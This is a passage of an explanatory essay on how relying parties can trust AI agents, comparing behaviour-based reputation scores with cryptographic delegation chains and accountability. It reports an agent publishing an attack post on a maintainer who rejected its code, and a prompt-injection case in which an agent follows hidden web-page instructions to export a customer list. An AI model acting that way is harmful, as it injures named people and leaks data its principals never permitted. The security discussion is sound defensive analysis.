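# Trusting AI agents by observed behaviour or by delegation chain, and the problem of initial accountability

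## Reliability, authority and accountability

An AI agent is software that plans and takes actions through other software, such as a browser, payment service or ordering system, with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents pair a large language model with a program that runs it in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process insurance claims, and some of these agents have begun to deal with agents that other people run. When two agents have no history together, each side needs some reason to trust the other.

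Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent needs machine parts and finds them offered for $20,000 by a supplier's agent it has never dealt with. The buyer's agent must decide whether to place the order. This makes it the relying party, which is the person, organisation or agent that must decide whether to deal with an agent. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within fixed limits, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. In mid-2026, people still negotiated on the suppliers' side.

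The supplier's agent has a principal, an operator and a developer. The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, here the supplier. The operator runs and configures the agent, and may be the supplier itself or a contractor. The developer built the model or the software around it, and probably does not know about the order. The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law it means someone who can bind a principal by contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026) warns against reading that legal power into the software term.

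### Three questions about a stranger's agent

A supplier's agent is reliable if it will perform, so that the right parts arrive on the agreed day. It has authority if the supplier permitted it to make this deal at this price. Accountability concerns who answers for it if the parts never come. A purchasing manager who phones an established firm rarely needs to separate the three, because knowing the firm's name largely settles all of them. With agents, any one can be present without the other two.

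An agent can be reliable without having authority or anyone who can be held accountable for it. For example, a firm closes a product line and withdraws its sales agent's mandate, but a former contractor keeps the agent running and uses it to sell the leftover stock. Every order arrives on time, but the firm never permitted the sales and disowns them, and nobody can find the contractor.

An agent called MJ Rathbun is an example of authority alone. In February 2026 it published an attack of about 1,100 words on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its contribution to the programming library matplotlib. Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), includes a statement from the operator, who had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, blog about the work and reply to comments without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack, and Shambaugh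 put the odds that the operator had directed or approved it at 20 per cent. Either way, the agent had its operator's permission to publish, but no one answered for what it did. The operator came forward only anonymously, and had spread the agent's work over several model providers so that no single company saw all of it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

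Accountability can exist without reliability or authority. For example, a supplier sells through an agent on a marketplace whose terms make every seller answer for whatever its agent signs. The supplier has capped its agent at $5,000 an order, but the agent, which is new and badly configured, ignores the cap, takes a $20,000 order and ships the wrong parts. The agent performed badly and had no authority to make the deal, but the buyer can still bring a claim against the supplier, a registered company, before the marketplace's arbitrator.

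### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountable" as general praise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the quality of behaving responsibly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can hold an actor to account. An agent that behaves impeccably may show something like the virtue, but the buyer who asks about the missing parts is asking about the mechanism.

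Much of the AI literature borrows its definition of accountability from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article about European Union institutions. It defines accountability as a relation with two sides. An actor owes a forum an explanation and a defence of what it did, and the forum can question the actor and judge its answers. The actor must also be at risk of consequences. A court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist can serve as the forum, and so could the marketplace's arbitrator. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, even if no one ever imposes them, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, and a body other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it.

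By this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing information does not make anyone answer to a forum. The Rathbun agent's posts, comments and code were all public, and its operator described the technical setup. But the operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack, and no forum could require an explanation.

The agent itself is hard to treat as the accountable actor because it can produce explanations on demand but cannot easily be made to face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses much the same test (a forum can request information from the agent, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent) and finds that today's AI fails it in too many cases. Reid and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can sanction an AI system and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to it.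 *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes how a human delegate's own exposure to consequences helps to keep the arrangement stable, whereas the consequences of delegating to an AI system fall on the people and organisations around it.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the same facts but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that because nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent, the agent's cryptographic identity must be the only basis for its accountability, and the only means of enforcement must be a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases payment when preset conditions hold. The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If the agent cannot bear consequences, the forum has nobody to sanction, even if it can identify the agent perfectly. A smart contract can confiscate a deposit, but the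 loss falls on whoever put up the money, so accountability again depends on a person or an organisation.

The relying party therefore needs an accountable party, meaning a person or organisation that it can find, that a forum can oblige to explain the agent's acts, and that can face consequences. *No One to Blame* (2026), which applies Bovens's definition to AI agents, draws on earlier work that places the duty to explain on developers and users. Bovens notes that courts often treat an organisation as a single actor, so they do not have to work out which official did what. For the $20,000 order, the accountable party can likewise be the supplier as a company rather than an individual within it.

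### Initial accountability

Initial accountability means that someone is accountable for an agent before it first acts towards a given relying party. Let *t₀* be the moment the supplier's agent first acts towards the buyer, for example by making an offer. Initial accountability is present if, at *t₀*, there is already someone whom the buyer could find, whom some forum could require to explain whatever the agent goes on to do, and who would bear the consequences.

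Whether the condition is met can differ from one buyer to the next. An agent with a thousand satisfied customers still has a first act towards the next customer, and a supplier that answers to the courts of its own country may be out of reach for a buyer in another. The condition does not depend on what the buyer believes, however. An accountable party may exist without the buyer having proof of it, and a careful buyer will then still hesitate.

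Accountability can be "initial" because the obligation to explain an act has to exist before the act, much as a borrower owes repayment from the day of the loan. Bovens describes accountability as retrospective, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) applies that description to software agents, but only the explanation comes after the act. Bovens also observes that actors anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust their conduct. A supplier within the arbitrator's reach therefore has a reason to configure its agent carefully before the first order comes in.

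Working out who is responsible after damage has occurred is a separate task, which investigators call attribution. The Institute for Security and Technology splits it into two problems. The first is identifying the source of an action, which is hard when an agent works across many services for long periods and leaves few traces of a human identity. The second is determining what can be done with that information. Even if investigators trace an act to a particular agent, any of several parties might be responsible: the developer, the platform that hosted the agent, the organisation that deployed it, the principal, and any adversary who manipulated it. Better records help more with the first problem than with the second. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) considers a task in which one agent delegates the work, another selects a service and the network coordinates the resources. It concludes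 that packet logs, the records of data passing between machines, cannot establish accountability on their own.

At *t₀* the buyer cannot count on an investigation succeeding or on getting its money back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports that participants at a workshop held by the institute saw value in assigning responsibility beforehand, for instance through strict liability (liability without proof of fault), so that a known party is responsible for each stage from model configuration to deployment. Initial accountability requires only that one party answer to this buyer, however the firms behind the agent later divide the cost.

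### Identifiers, keys, signatures and credentials

The buyer's agent receives only messages over a network, so any evidence about the parties behind the supplier's agent must also arrive in messages.

An identifier is a string of characters, such as an account name or a web address, that picks out one agent or account. Since a stranger can type in somebody else's identifier, systems tie identifiers to key pairs. A key pair is two mathematically linked values that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. If the method is sound and the keys are long enough, working out the private key from the public one would take too much computation to be feasible.

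To sign a message, the supplier's agent computes a digital signature from the message and its own private key. The buyer's agent then checks the signature against the message and the public key. The check succeeds only if the signer had the matching private key and nobody has altered the message since.

A valid signature proves control of a key but does not by itself identify who controls it. Anyone can quickly generate thousands of key pairs without giving a name or asking permission. If the buyer's agent receives fifty messages with valid signatures from one key, it can tell that all fifty came from whoever controls that key, but that person may have stolen it.

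A credential adds a further party, because it is a signed statement in which an issuer asserts something about a subject, such as that a certain key belongs to a certain company. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, and an agent called AgentX. An ownership record binds AgentX to Alice as the human responsible for it, which concerns accountability. Separately, Alice issues a delegation credential that gives AgentX the authority to trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times. That authority would cover a $20,000 order placed within the window.

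But "Alice" is also an identifier tied to a key. The buyer can verify that whoever controls Alice's key set AgentX's limit. To establish whether Alice is a solvent trader with an address or a newly invented name, the buyer must rely on others who have vouched for the key, because further statements signed with the same key add no evidence. A delegation chain, which is a series of signed grants of authority leading from a principal to the agent making a request, depends on outside vouching in the same way.

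### Grounds of trust and the three governance tiers

Reid and colleagues define trust as a stance that one actor takes towards another, and trustworthiness as the property that warrants that stance. Either can exist without the other, as when a buyer trusts a fraud or turns away an honest newcomer. The buyer needs a ground for trust that tracks trustworthiness, and the report distinguishes three. The first is provenance, which is direct knowledge of the counterparty. The second is mediation, in which a third party vouches for the counterparty. The third is inference from behaviour over repeated dealings, which the report warns a counterparty can manipulate.

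A buyer can make inferences from an agent's behaviour using its track record, the stored history of its past conduct. A delegation chain relies on provenance or mediation, because it has to lead back to a party that the buyer already knows or that someone the buyer trusts will vouch for.

The available grounds for trust depend on how much governance the two agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

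| Tier | Common governance | Ground of trust available | The $20,000 order in this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Provenance | Buyer and supplier are divisions of one company |
| Federated | Several organisations accept one set of rules | Mediation, through the shared framework | Both trade on a marketplace that binds its members |
| Open | No central authority | Inference from behaviour, unless trustworthy public infrastructure exists | The agents meet on the open internet |

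The buyer can observe behaviour in any tier, but in the open tier it may have nothing else to rely on. Organisations enter a tier by choosing where to deploy, and they can misjudge which tier they are in. For example, a company that built its service agent for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as one of those customers sends an agent instead.

Strangers in the open tier can try to improve their position by voluntarily adopting shared standards and checking one another's credentials. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for this are mature, but there is no issuer that relying parties widely trust. Their model is Let's Encrypt, the free service whose certificates let browsers open encrypted connections to websites. An equivalent for agents would solve only part of the problem, because a Let's Encrypt certificate shows that the holder controls a web address,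 not who the holder is. A buyer who meets the supplier's agent on the open internet may therefore verify every signature it sends without learning who would answer for the $20,000. The buyer would then have to judge the agent by its conduct alone.

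## How trust is computed from observed behaviour

Behaviour-based trust rests on an agent's track record. A buyer that has dealt with the supplier's agent before can consult its own files, and a buyer that has not can ask others who have. To reach a decision about the $20,000 order, most systems compute a reputation score from these past outcomes and compare it with a minimum the buyer has set.

### From outcomes to a record

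The process starts when somebody observes how a deal turned out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents can hand work to one another, distinguishes checking the result of a task from monitoring the work while it is under way. A buyer of machine parts can easily check whether the right parts came on the agreed day, but it can rarely monitor the work, because the supplier's agent runs on somebody else's computers.

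The observer then records the outcome under an identifier, usually an account name or a public key. If the agent's operator can switch to a new identifier, the bad outcomes stay with the old one. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) avoids this problem by assuming that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity, but nothing enforces that assumption on the open internet.

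Few buyers deal with the same supplier often enough to build a useful record alone, so most systems also collect reports from others, some of which may be false. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) defines reputation as a collective perception of an entity's trustworthiness, drawn from public information such as ratings and reviews. A marketplace can store the reports centrally, as eBay does, or buyers can keep their own and share them when asked.

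### The beta formula

Suppose the marketplace has reports of *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones for the supplier's agent. Jøsang and Ismail estimate the probability that the next outcome will be good as

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each observed outcome then shifts weight towards the success rates that make that outcome more probable. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, and the formula gives its mean. In effect, every agent starts with one good and one bad outcome before any are observed.

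With 48 good outcomes in 50, the supplier's agent scores 49/52, or 0.94. An agent with no record scores 1/2 because *r* and *s* are both zero, not because half of all new agents perform well. One good outcome raises its score to 2/3, which is more cautious than the 100% that a plain success rate would give.

A buyer can record an outcome as partly good and partly bad, such as half of each when the parts arrive a week late. Jøsang and Ismail also give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions. Suppose a $20,000 order counts as one full outcome and smaller orders count in proportion. If the agent's 50 past orders were for $200 each, together they count as half an outcome, and its score drops from 0.94 to 0.59.

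As ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the beta model assumes that each party has a fixed probability of success. It therefore gives an outcome from two years ago the same weight as yesterday's, which is a poor fit for software whose operator can replace the underlying model overnight. To give recent outcomes more weight, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new outcome comes in. With a factor of 0.9, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

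Under this rule, the score depends on when the failures happened. If the supplier's agent failed on its first two orders and then succeeded 48 times, its discounted score is 0.92. If the two failures came last, the score is 0.76. Without discounting, both histories give 0.94. The drawback is that discounting limits how much trust any agent can earn. At a factor of 0.9, the discounted outcomes cannot add up to more than ten, so even an agent that has never failed cannot score above 11/12.

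Jøsang and Ismail also discount reports according to the source's record. If a buyer with five good dealings and no bad ones reports ten good outcomes with the supplier's agent, the report counts as about 2.9 good outcomes. It counts as 9.9 if the buyer has 1,000 good dealings, and as nothing if the buyer has no record. The scheme assumes that parties who trade honestly also report honestly, but a firm that always ships on time may still have a motive to report unfairly on a competitor.

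### EigenTrust and the peers trusted in advance

Weighting reports by the reporter's reputation is circular, because that reputation depends on further reports. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents an algorithm that solves for everyone's reputation at once. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where the participants, or peers, were computers that exchanged files directly and risked downloading fake or corrupted ones.

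Each peer *i* subtracts the number of unsatisfactory dealings it has had with peer *j* from the number of satisfactory ones. It replaces negative results with zero, then divides each result by the sum of its results for all peers. The resulting shares add up to 1, and *cᵢⱼ* is the share that *i* gives to *j*. The division prevents a peer from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. However, the method loses information, because a supplier that has cheated peer *i* and a supplier that *i* has never met both get zero.

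Let *C* be the matrix of these shares and *t* the list of everyone's global trust values. The algorithm repeats the following update until the values settle:

*t*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ *t*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *a* *p*

In the first term, each peer passes its current trust to the peers it has rated well, in proportion to the shares it gave them. Peers that receive more trust have more to pass on in the next round. The second term sends a fixed fraction *a* of all trust in every round to a few peers that the network trusts in advance. The list *p* divides this fraction among them, typically equally, and gives every other peer zero.

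The computation also starts from *p*, and any peer that has rated nobody well uses *p* in place of its own ratings. But the main purpose of the pre-trusted peers is to break up rings of peers who rate one another highly. Suppose ten agents rate only each other, and no one outside the ring rates them well. With *a* set to 0.1, the ring loses a tenth of its trust in every round and ends up with none, whereas with *a* set to zero it would keep whatever trust it had at the start.

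Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential" and recommend choosing very few, such as the network's designers, because the results suffer if one of them belongs to a ring of colluding peers. Somebody has to choose these peers before the algorithm has computed any trust values, so EigenTrust extends trust from parties whom people already had some other reason to trust.

EigenTrust kept fake files to around 10 per cent of downloads in simulations where malicious peers acted independently and made up to 70 per cent of the network. Most of those fake files came from honest users' mistakes. But Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that the algorithm performs poorly against an organised attack that combines two kinds of malicious peer.

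A newcomer to EigenTrust starts with a trust value of zero. Kamvar and colleagues chose this so that a peer with a bad reputation would not benefit from rejoining under a new identity. To give newcomers some chance of building a record, they had simulated users pick a peer with zero trust 10 per cent of the time. The beta formula instead starts an unknown agent in the middle of its scale. In both systems, a newcomer's initial score depends only on the designers' choice.

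### Setting the threshold

EigenTrust values are shares of a fixed total, so they can rank suppliers but do not indicate how likely any of them is to deliver. A beta score is an estimate of that probability, so the buyer can weigh it directly against the possible gain and loss.

Suppose the buyer pays in advance. It ends up $2,000 better off than with its next-best option if the parts arrive, and loses $20,000 if they do not. On average, the order is worth placing only if the probability of success is above 20,000/22,000, or about 0.91. The supplier's agent, at 0.94, is above that threshold, and a newcomer at 0.5 is well below it. If missing parts would also halt a production line, at a further cost of $30,000, the threshold rises to 0.96, and the supplier's agent falls short despite 48 good outcomes in 50.

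Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from trust, which is a private threshold that depends on the task. Two buyers can therefore look at the same score and reasonably make opposite decisions.

### Proposals for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues describe three ways to keep reputations for AI agents. A ledger that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain, would record whether the agent completed each task, what resources it used and whether it kept to deadlines and constraints. They acknowledge that an agent could build an excellent record by accepting only easy work. A "web of trust" would replace a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill, so that a buyer of machine parts could ignore a supplier's record in office furniture.

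The third model scores how the agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety protocols. This might catch an agent that gets good results by dangerous means. But the paper notes that an AI model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it, so a score for clear explanations could reward agents that merely explain themselves well.

Under any of these models, the client could sign a receipt after each job stating which agent completed which task, to what specification and on what date. If an error were found later, even after the dispute period had closed, the agent's score would still fall.

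*NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026) makes trust expire within minutes. Pelto published it in April as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and that version expired on 6 October 2026. In NBTP, independent services called oracle scanners rate samples of an agent's output for incoherence, hallucination and what Pelto calls "alignment friction". Each relying party uses the scanners' signed results to compute its own trust score for the agent, between 0 and 1.

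An agent that has completed probation counts as trusted if its score is 0.7 or above and as suspect if its score is from 0.4 up to 0.7. Below 0.4, it enters quarantine and must repeat the entry test. Without new scans, the score decays exponentially, by default at a rate of 0.001 per second, so an agent with a perfect score becomes suspect after about six minutes and enters quarantine after about fifteen.

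A newcomer that passes the entry test starts with a score of 0.5, or 0.65 if it has a verified link to a human. The extra 0.15 does not depend on the agent's behaviour. The draft's rules for newcomers appear to contradict one another. They cap the score at its starting value during probation but require a score of 0.7 to leave probation, so if they were applied literally, no newcomer could become trusted.

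A more basic problem for the buyer is that NBTP measures how far an agent departs from its own usual pattern. Pelto therefore describes the result as a risk indicator, not a verdict. A supplier's agent that has always shipped late would show no deviation. The scanners also don't check whether any parts arrived, because they examine only text.

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, which instead tests an agent before anyone relies on it. AgentTrust is an open-source research project that the software company does not offer as a supported product. Agents that use Agent2Agent, an open protocol for communication between agents, publish an "agent card" that lists their skills. AgentTrust reads the card and generates test requests to see whether the agent stays within those skills.

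For a weather agent, the tests include ordinary questions about current weather and requests clearly outside its job, such as scheduling a meeting. They also include near misses, such as "How much snow did Boston get last winter?", which sounds like a weather question but asks for historical data. A second language model grades the replies. If the testers have access to the agent's internal logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used.

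An agent can lose a good grade because of what the logs show about its tool use. A single call to a tool that its card does not cover reduces its whole trust score to zero, even if the agent then politely refuses the out-of-scope request. If it uses a permitted tool on an out-of-scope request, it loses half its marks for that test. The weather agent gets zero for a question about Tokyo's current weather if it answers from what its model learned in training without looking anything up.

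Red Hat found that violations cluster around the near misses, but gives no figures for how many the tests catch. It warns that the grading model may share the tested agent's weaknesses, and so far the tests cover only single exchanges. A supplier is also unlikely to open its logs to a stranger, so the buyer of machine parts would probably see only the replies. The buyer would then give full marks to the agent that used a tool it never declared and then refused politely.

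### The case for judging by conduct

An agent's track record is evidence about whether it will deliver, which is what the buyer wants to predict. Past conduct has predictive value, at least among human traders. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports figures for one day's sales in February 1999 by sellers with between 5 and 20 positive ratings. Of these sales, 0.7 per cent led to a neutral or negative rating when the seller had no earlier one, compared with 2.5 per cent when the seller had exactly one.

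A record can also reveal that an agent has changed. Its operator may switch to another model, or an attacker may plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and all its keys and credentials will still be valid. If an agent fails once after a long unbroken run of good outcomes, a forgetting factor of 0.9 lowers its score from 0.92 to 0.83, below the 0.91 that the buyer requires for an ordinary $20,000 order. The lower score warns later buyers, but only after one order has failed.

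AgentLair's *The Behavioral Trust Thesis* (2026) bases its argument largely on this gap between checking an agent's credentials and seeing what it does next. It also objects that an agent with two flawless years across 500 deployments has to start from zero at each new organisation. To fix this, AgentLair proposes a portable score modelled on FICO, the American consumer credit score.

AgentLair is building such a scoring service, and Pelto's company, NirvanAI, runs the reference version of NBTP's entry test. Both therefore have a commercial interest in persuading people that identity checks are not enough. Their point about changed behaviour still holds, because a valid signature only proves control of a key. AgentLair's claim to avoid the manipulation common in ratings is weaker, because it relies on signed observations from the systems where an agent has worked, and the agent's operator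 might own some of those systems.

Behaviour-based trust also works where no widely trusted body exists to vouch for strangers. For example, two buyers who have kept notes on a supplier can compare them without a certificate from anyone. The more elaborate systems lose part of this advantage. EigenTrust needs pre-trusted peers, NBTP needs registered scanners, and credentials in a web of trust are only as reliable as the parties that issue them.

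Finally, records give people a reason to behave well. Tomašev and colleagues expect reputation to become a valuable asset for AI agents, since a damaged one would reduce future earnings. The incentive acts on whoever collects those earnings, and it works only if a good record increases them.

Resnick and colleagues tested the effect of a seller's reputation in a controlled experiment with one of their co-authors, John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards on eBay. Swanson's established account had a net score of more than 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, on the established account and the other on a new one. The two lots went on sale two weeks apart, on pages with different designs, and all buyers got the same service.

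In the 198 usable pairs, lots from the established account sold 63 per cent of the time and lots from the new accounts 56 per cent. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 per cent more to the established account.

That estimate is uncertain. It passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.044), but its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. Buyers who had previously left feedback for Swanson's established account were more active in its auctions, so part of the premium may reflect personal experience rather than the public score. In a second experiment with 35 pairs, one or two negative ratings on a new account had no measurable effect. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score and never opened the detailed feedback.

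Buyers paid less to new accounts, even though these were just as reliable. The experiment supports the argument about incentives, because a seller with a good record earns more and so has something to lose. It can't show whether sellers with better records behave better, because the service was the same throughout.

Whether an 8.1 per cent premium is enough to deter fraud depends on how much future business the seller expects. A seller who takes the money and ships nothing gains at most the price of one order. Losing the premium on twelve or thirteen later orders of the same size would cancel that gain. A supplier that expects years of trade therefore has a good reason to send the $20,000 worth of parts, but one that plans to abandon its account after this order does not.

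## How a delegation chain shows who answers for an agent

A delegation chain can show a buyer which company is behind a supplier's account, which makes the supplier easier to pursue if it takes the money and abandons the account. Because the chain consists of permissions, an agent can present a complete one before it has done anything.

### Three grants and a $20,000 order

Suppose the supplier authorises its sales manager to accept orders of up to $50,000. The manager authorises an agent to accept orders of up to $25,000. The agent authorises a sub-agent, which handles routine reorders, to accept orders of up to $5,000.

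Each authorisation is a grant, a signed message that contains the recipient's public key, the limits on what the recipient may do, an expiry time and a rule on whether the recipient may pass the authority on. The company signs the manager's grant with its own private key. The manager signs the agent's grant with the private key that matches the public key in the manager's grant, and the agent signs the sub-agent's grant in the same way. Anyone who has the company's public key can therefore check all three grants.

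When the buyer's agent places its $20,000 order, the sub-agent sends back an acceptance and attaches the three grants. Every signature is valid, but the sub-agent cannot accept the order. Its authority is the smallest limit between it and the company:

min($50,000, $25,000, $5,000) = $5,000

The agent that created it could accept, because the smaller of $50,000 and $25,000 is $25,000. The buyer should therefore ask that agent for an acceptance.

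Nobody in the chain can pass on more authority than they have. If the agent had written $40,000 into the sub-agent's grant, the sub-agent could still accept only $25,000. A cautious buyer would reject the whole chain, since the oversized grant suggests that someone has misconfigured the agent or taken it over. The same rule applies to other limits. If the manager may sell parts and furniture but authorises the agent to sell only parts, the sub-agent cannot sell furniture, even if its own grant includes furniture.

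The sub-agent might instead split the $20,000 order into four orders of $5,000. Each is within the sub-agent's limit per order, so the supplier needs to cap the total as well. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose grants contain both kinds of cap. The buyer can't tell from the chain alone whether an order would exceed the cap on the total, because that depends on what the sub-agent has sold to everyone else. Even the supplier can get it wrong, since it may check two orders that arrive together against the same remaining balance. The system therefore reserves each order's amount before approving it.

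The agent can produce the sub-agent's narrower permission in two ways, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login and identity standards. It can ask a central server for a token (data that a program presents to show what it may do) with a lower limit. This keeps the supplier in control of every grant, but each request adds a delay. Or the agent can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This works offline, but the supplier may never learn that the sub-agent's permission exists.

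### The buyer's checks

King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, set out what agents from different organisations should verify about each other. Most of the following checks come from their requirements. The buyer's agent can carry them out in this order:

1. It verifies each signature back to the root of trust, the key at the start of the chain, and confirms that it already accepts that key. This excludes altered grants and invented chains. A fraudster can easily generate four key pairs and sign a consistent set of grants from a company that doesn't exist. But as Sharif points out in *Agent Identity Framework* (2026), a key that an agent has made for itself gives the other side no reason to believe its claims.

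2. It compares each grant with the one before it. This excludes anyone who hands out more authority than they received. It also enforces limits on depth: if the manager allowed the agent to delegate only one level further, the sub-agent cannot create a sub-agent of its own.

3. It checks that no grant has expired and asks whether anyone has cancelled one. This excludes agents whose mandate has ended, such as the one that the former contractor kept running. King and colleagues recommend allowing for clocks that differ by about five minutes. If the buyer can't get an answer about cancellation, they suggest rejecting the request where the stakes are high, and otherwise accepting it and verifying later. A buyer about to prepay $20,000 should reject it.

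4. It sends the other agent a random number to sign with the private key that matches the last grant. This excludes a thief who has copied the grants, perhaps from a log file, but not one who has also stolen the private key.

5. It compares the order with the limits that apply to the agent accepting it. This excludes the use of genuine authority for something it doesn't cover. The sub-agent's acceptance passes every earlier check and fails here.

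6. It obtains a signed receipt that contains the order, the grants and the time. This excludes a later denial that the supplier's agent accepted the order, or a dispute over whose authority it used. The receipt cannot stop a bad order, but it gives an arbitrator something to question the supplier about. Ordinary logs are often inadequate for this, because, as Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe, they record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom.

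If the agent with the $25,000 limit accepts the order and its chain passes verification, the buyer knows before paying that the supplier company authorised the sale. There is then initial accountability, as long as a court or the marketplace's arbitrator can reach the company. The parts may still never arrive, because a valid chain does not prevent a harmful act.

The fifth check works only if a machine can read the limits. "At most $25,000 per order" is easy to compare with an order, but "no risky customers" is not. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce on their own. They suggest that the manager write instructions in ordinary language, a language model translate them into formal rules, and the manager approve the rules before they take effect.

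### Acting as the user or on the user's behalf

Many agents have no grant of their own and use their user's login. If the sales manager's agent does this, it is impersonating the manager, and every system it uses records the manager as the one who acted.

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a company blog post, gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and follows its hidden instructions to export a customer list. The security log records an ordinary export at 2 a.m. by an employee with the right permissions, with no sign that a machine was involved.

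South's October 2025 white paper recommends that agents stop impersonating users and instead carry a token that names both the user and the agent. In the usual format, the "sub" (subject) field identifies the user who delegated the authority, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. Darinor traces the technique to RFC 8693, a token exchange standard published in January 2020.

The manager still appears in the two-name token and can still be asked why the agent had its authority, but an investigator can now tell the manager's acts from the agent's. The second name also makes limits enforceable. An agent that impersonates the manager has the manager's full $50,000 authority, and its $25,000 limit is only an instruction it could ignore. The company also couldn't stop that agent without locking out the manager.

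Agents that operate a web browser are harder to tell apart from their users, because they click the same buttons a person would. South describes a partial remedy called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent attaches a signature to its web requests. A website can then tell which agent platform sent a request, but the signature does not show that the user permitted a particular purchase.

### The user, agent and delegation tokens

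In a January 2025 paper, South and colleagues show how a website could verify an agent's authority with technology that most websites already use. Their method builds on OAuth 2.0, which lets people give one service limited access to another without sharing a password, such as letting a calendar app read an itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login service, the OpenID Provider, which confirms to other sites who the user is.

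In the proposed scheme, the sales manager first logs in to the provider, which issues and signs a user ID token, the same kind people already use for everyday logins. The manager then registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which contains a unique identifier and can describe the agent's capabilities and known limitations.

The manager then signs a delegation token, the new part of the design. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and it can include an address where others can check whether the permission has been cancelled. It also refers to the two ID tokens, for instance by including a hash of each (a short fingerprint computed from the token's contents). If someone attached the manager's permission to another agent, the fingerprints would not match. The buyer checks all three tokens and can ask the provider about both the manager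 and the agent.

The result is only as informative as the identity behind the user token, which South and colleagues allow to be an email account, a workplace account or a stronger form of digital identity. If the buyer learns only that the owner of a free email account approved the sale, it still does not know who is accountable, even though all three tokens are valid. The delegation token also covers only the step from a person to an agent. To show that the manager speaks for the company, the supplier has to provide a further grant or use a workplace login service that the buyer accepts.

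The paper discusses verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed statements, as an alternative that depends less on a central provider. With them, the supplier's agent could reveal only the facts the buyer needs. But OAuth and OpenID Connect already have well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens, and South and colleagues expect many systems to combine the two approaches.

### Signed payment mandates

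The supplier also needs to know who answers for the buyer's payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which South describes, addresses this with mandates. These are signed records of what a user has told an agent to buy.

Suppose the buyer's purchasing manager wants 400 bearings by 1 March for no more than $20,000. The manager signs these conditions as an Intent Mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, the manager approves that exact purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the manager has authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself, but only for an offer that precisely meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate.

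In the second case, no person has seen the final purchase, so the protection depends on how carefully the manager wrote the conditions. If the manager forgot to set a delivery date, an offer to deliver the bearings next year would qualify.

Fraud can also occur between approval and payment, for instance if someone changes the supplier's bank account number after the manager approves the invoice. Blackburn and colleagues guard against this by computing a hash of the payer, payee, account, amount, currency and other details. The manager approves that hash, and the system issues a credential that can pay only for that transaction. Changing the account number changes the hash, so the payment fails.

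### Who may stand at the root

So far, the supplier's chain has started with a company. *The Human Root of Trust*, an anonymous paper published in February 2026, has as its central principle "Every agent must trace to a human". It requires every chain to start with a principal who is one biometrically unique human being, not a company.

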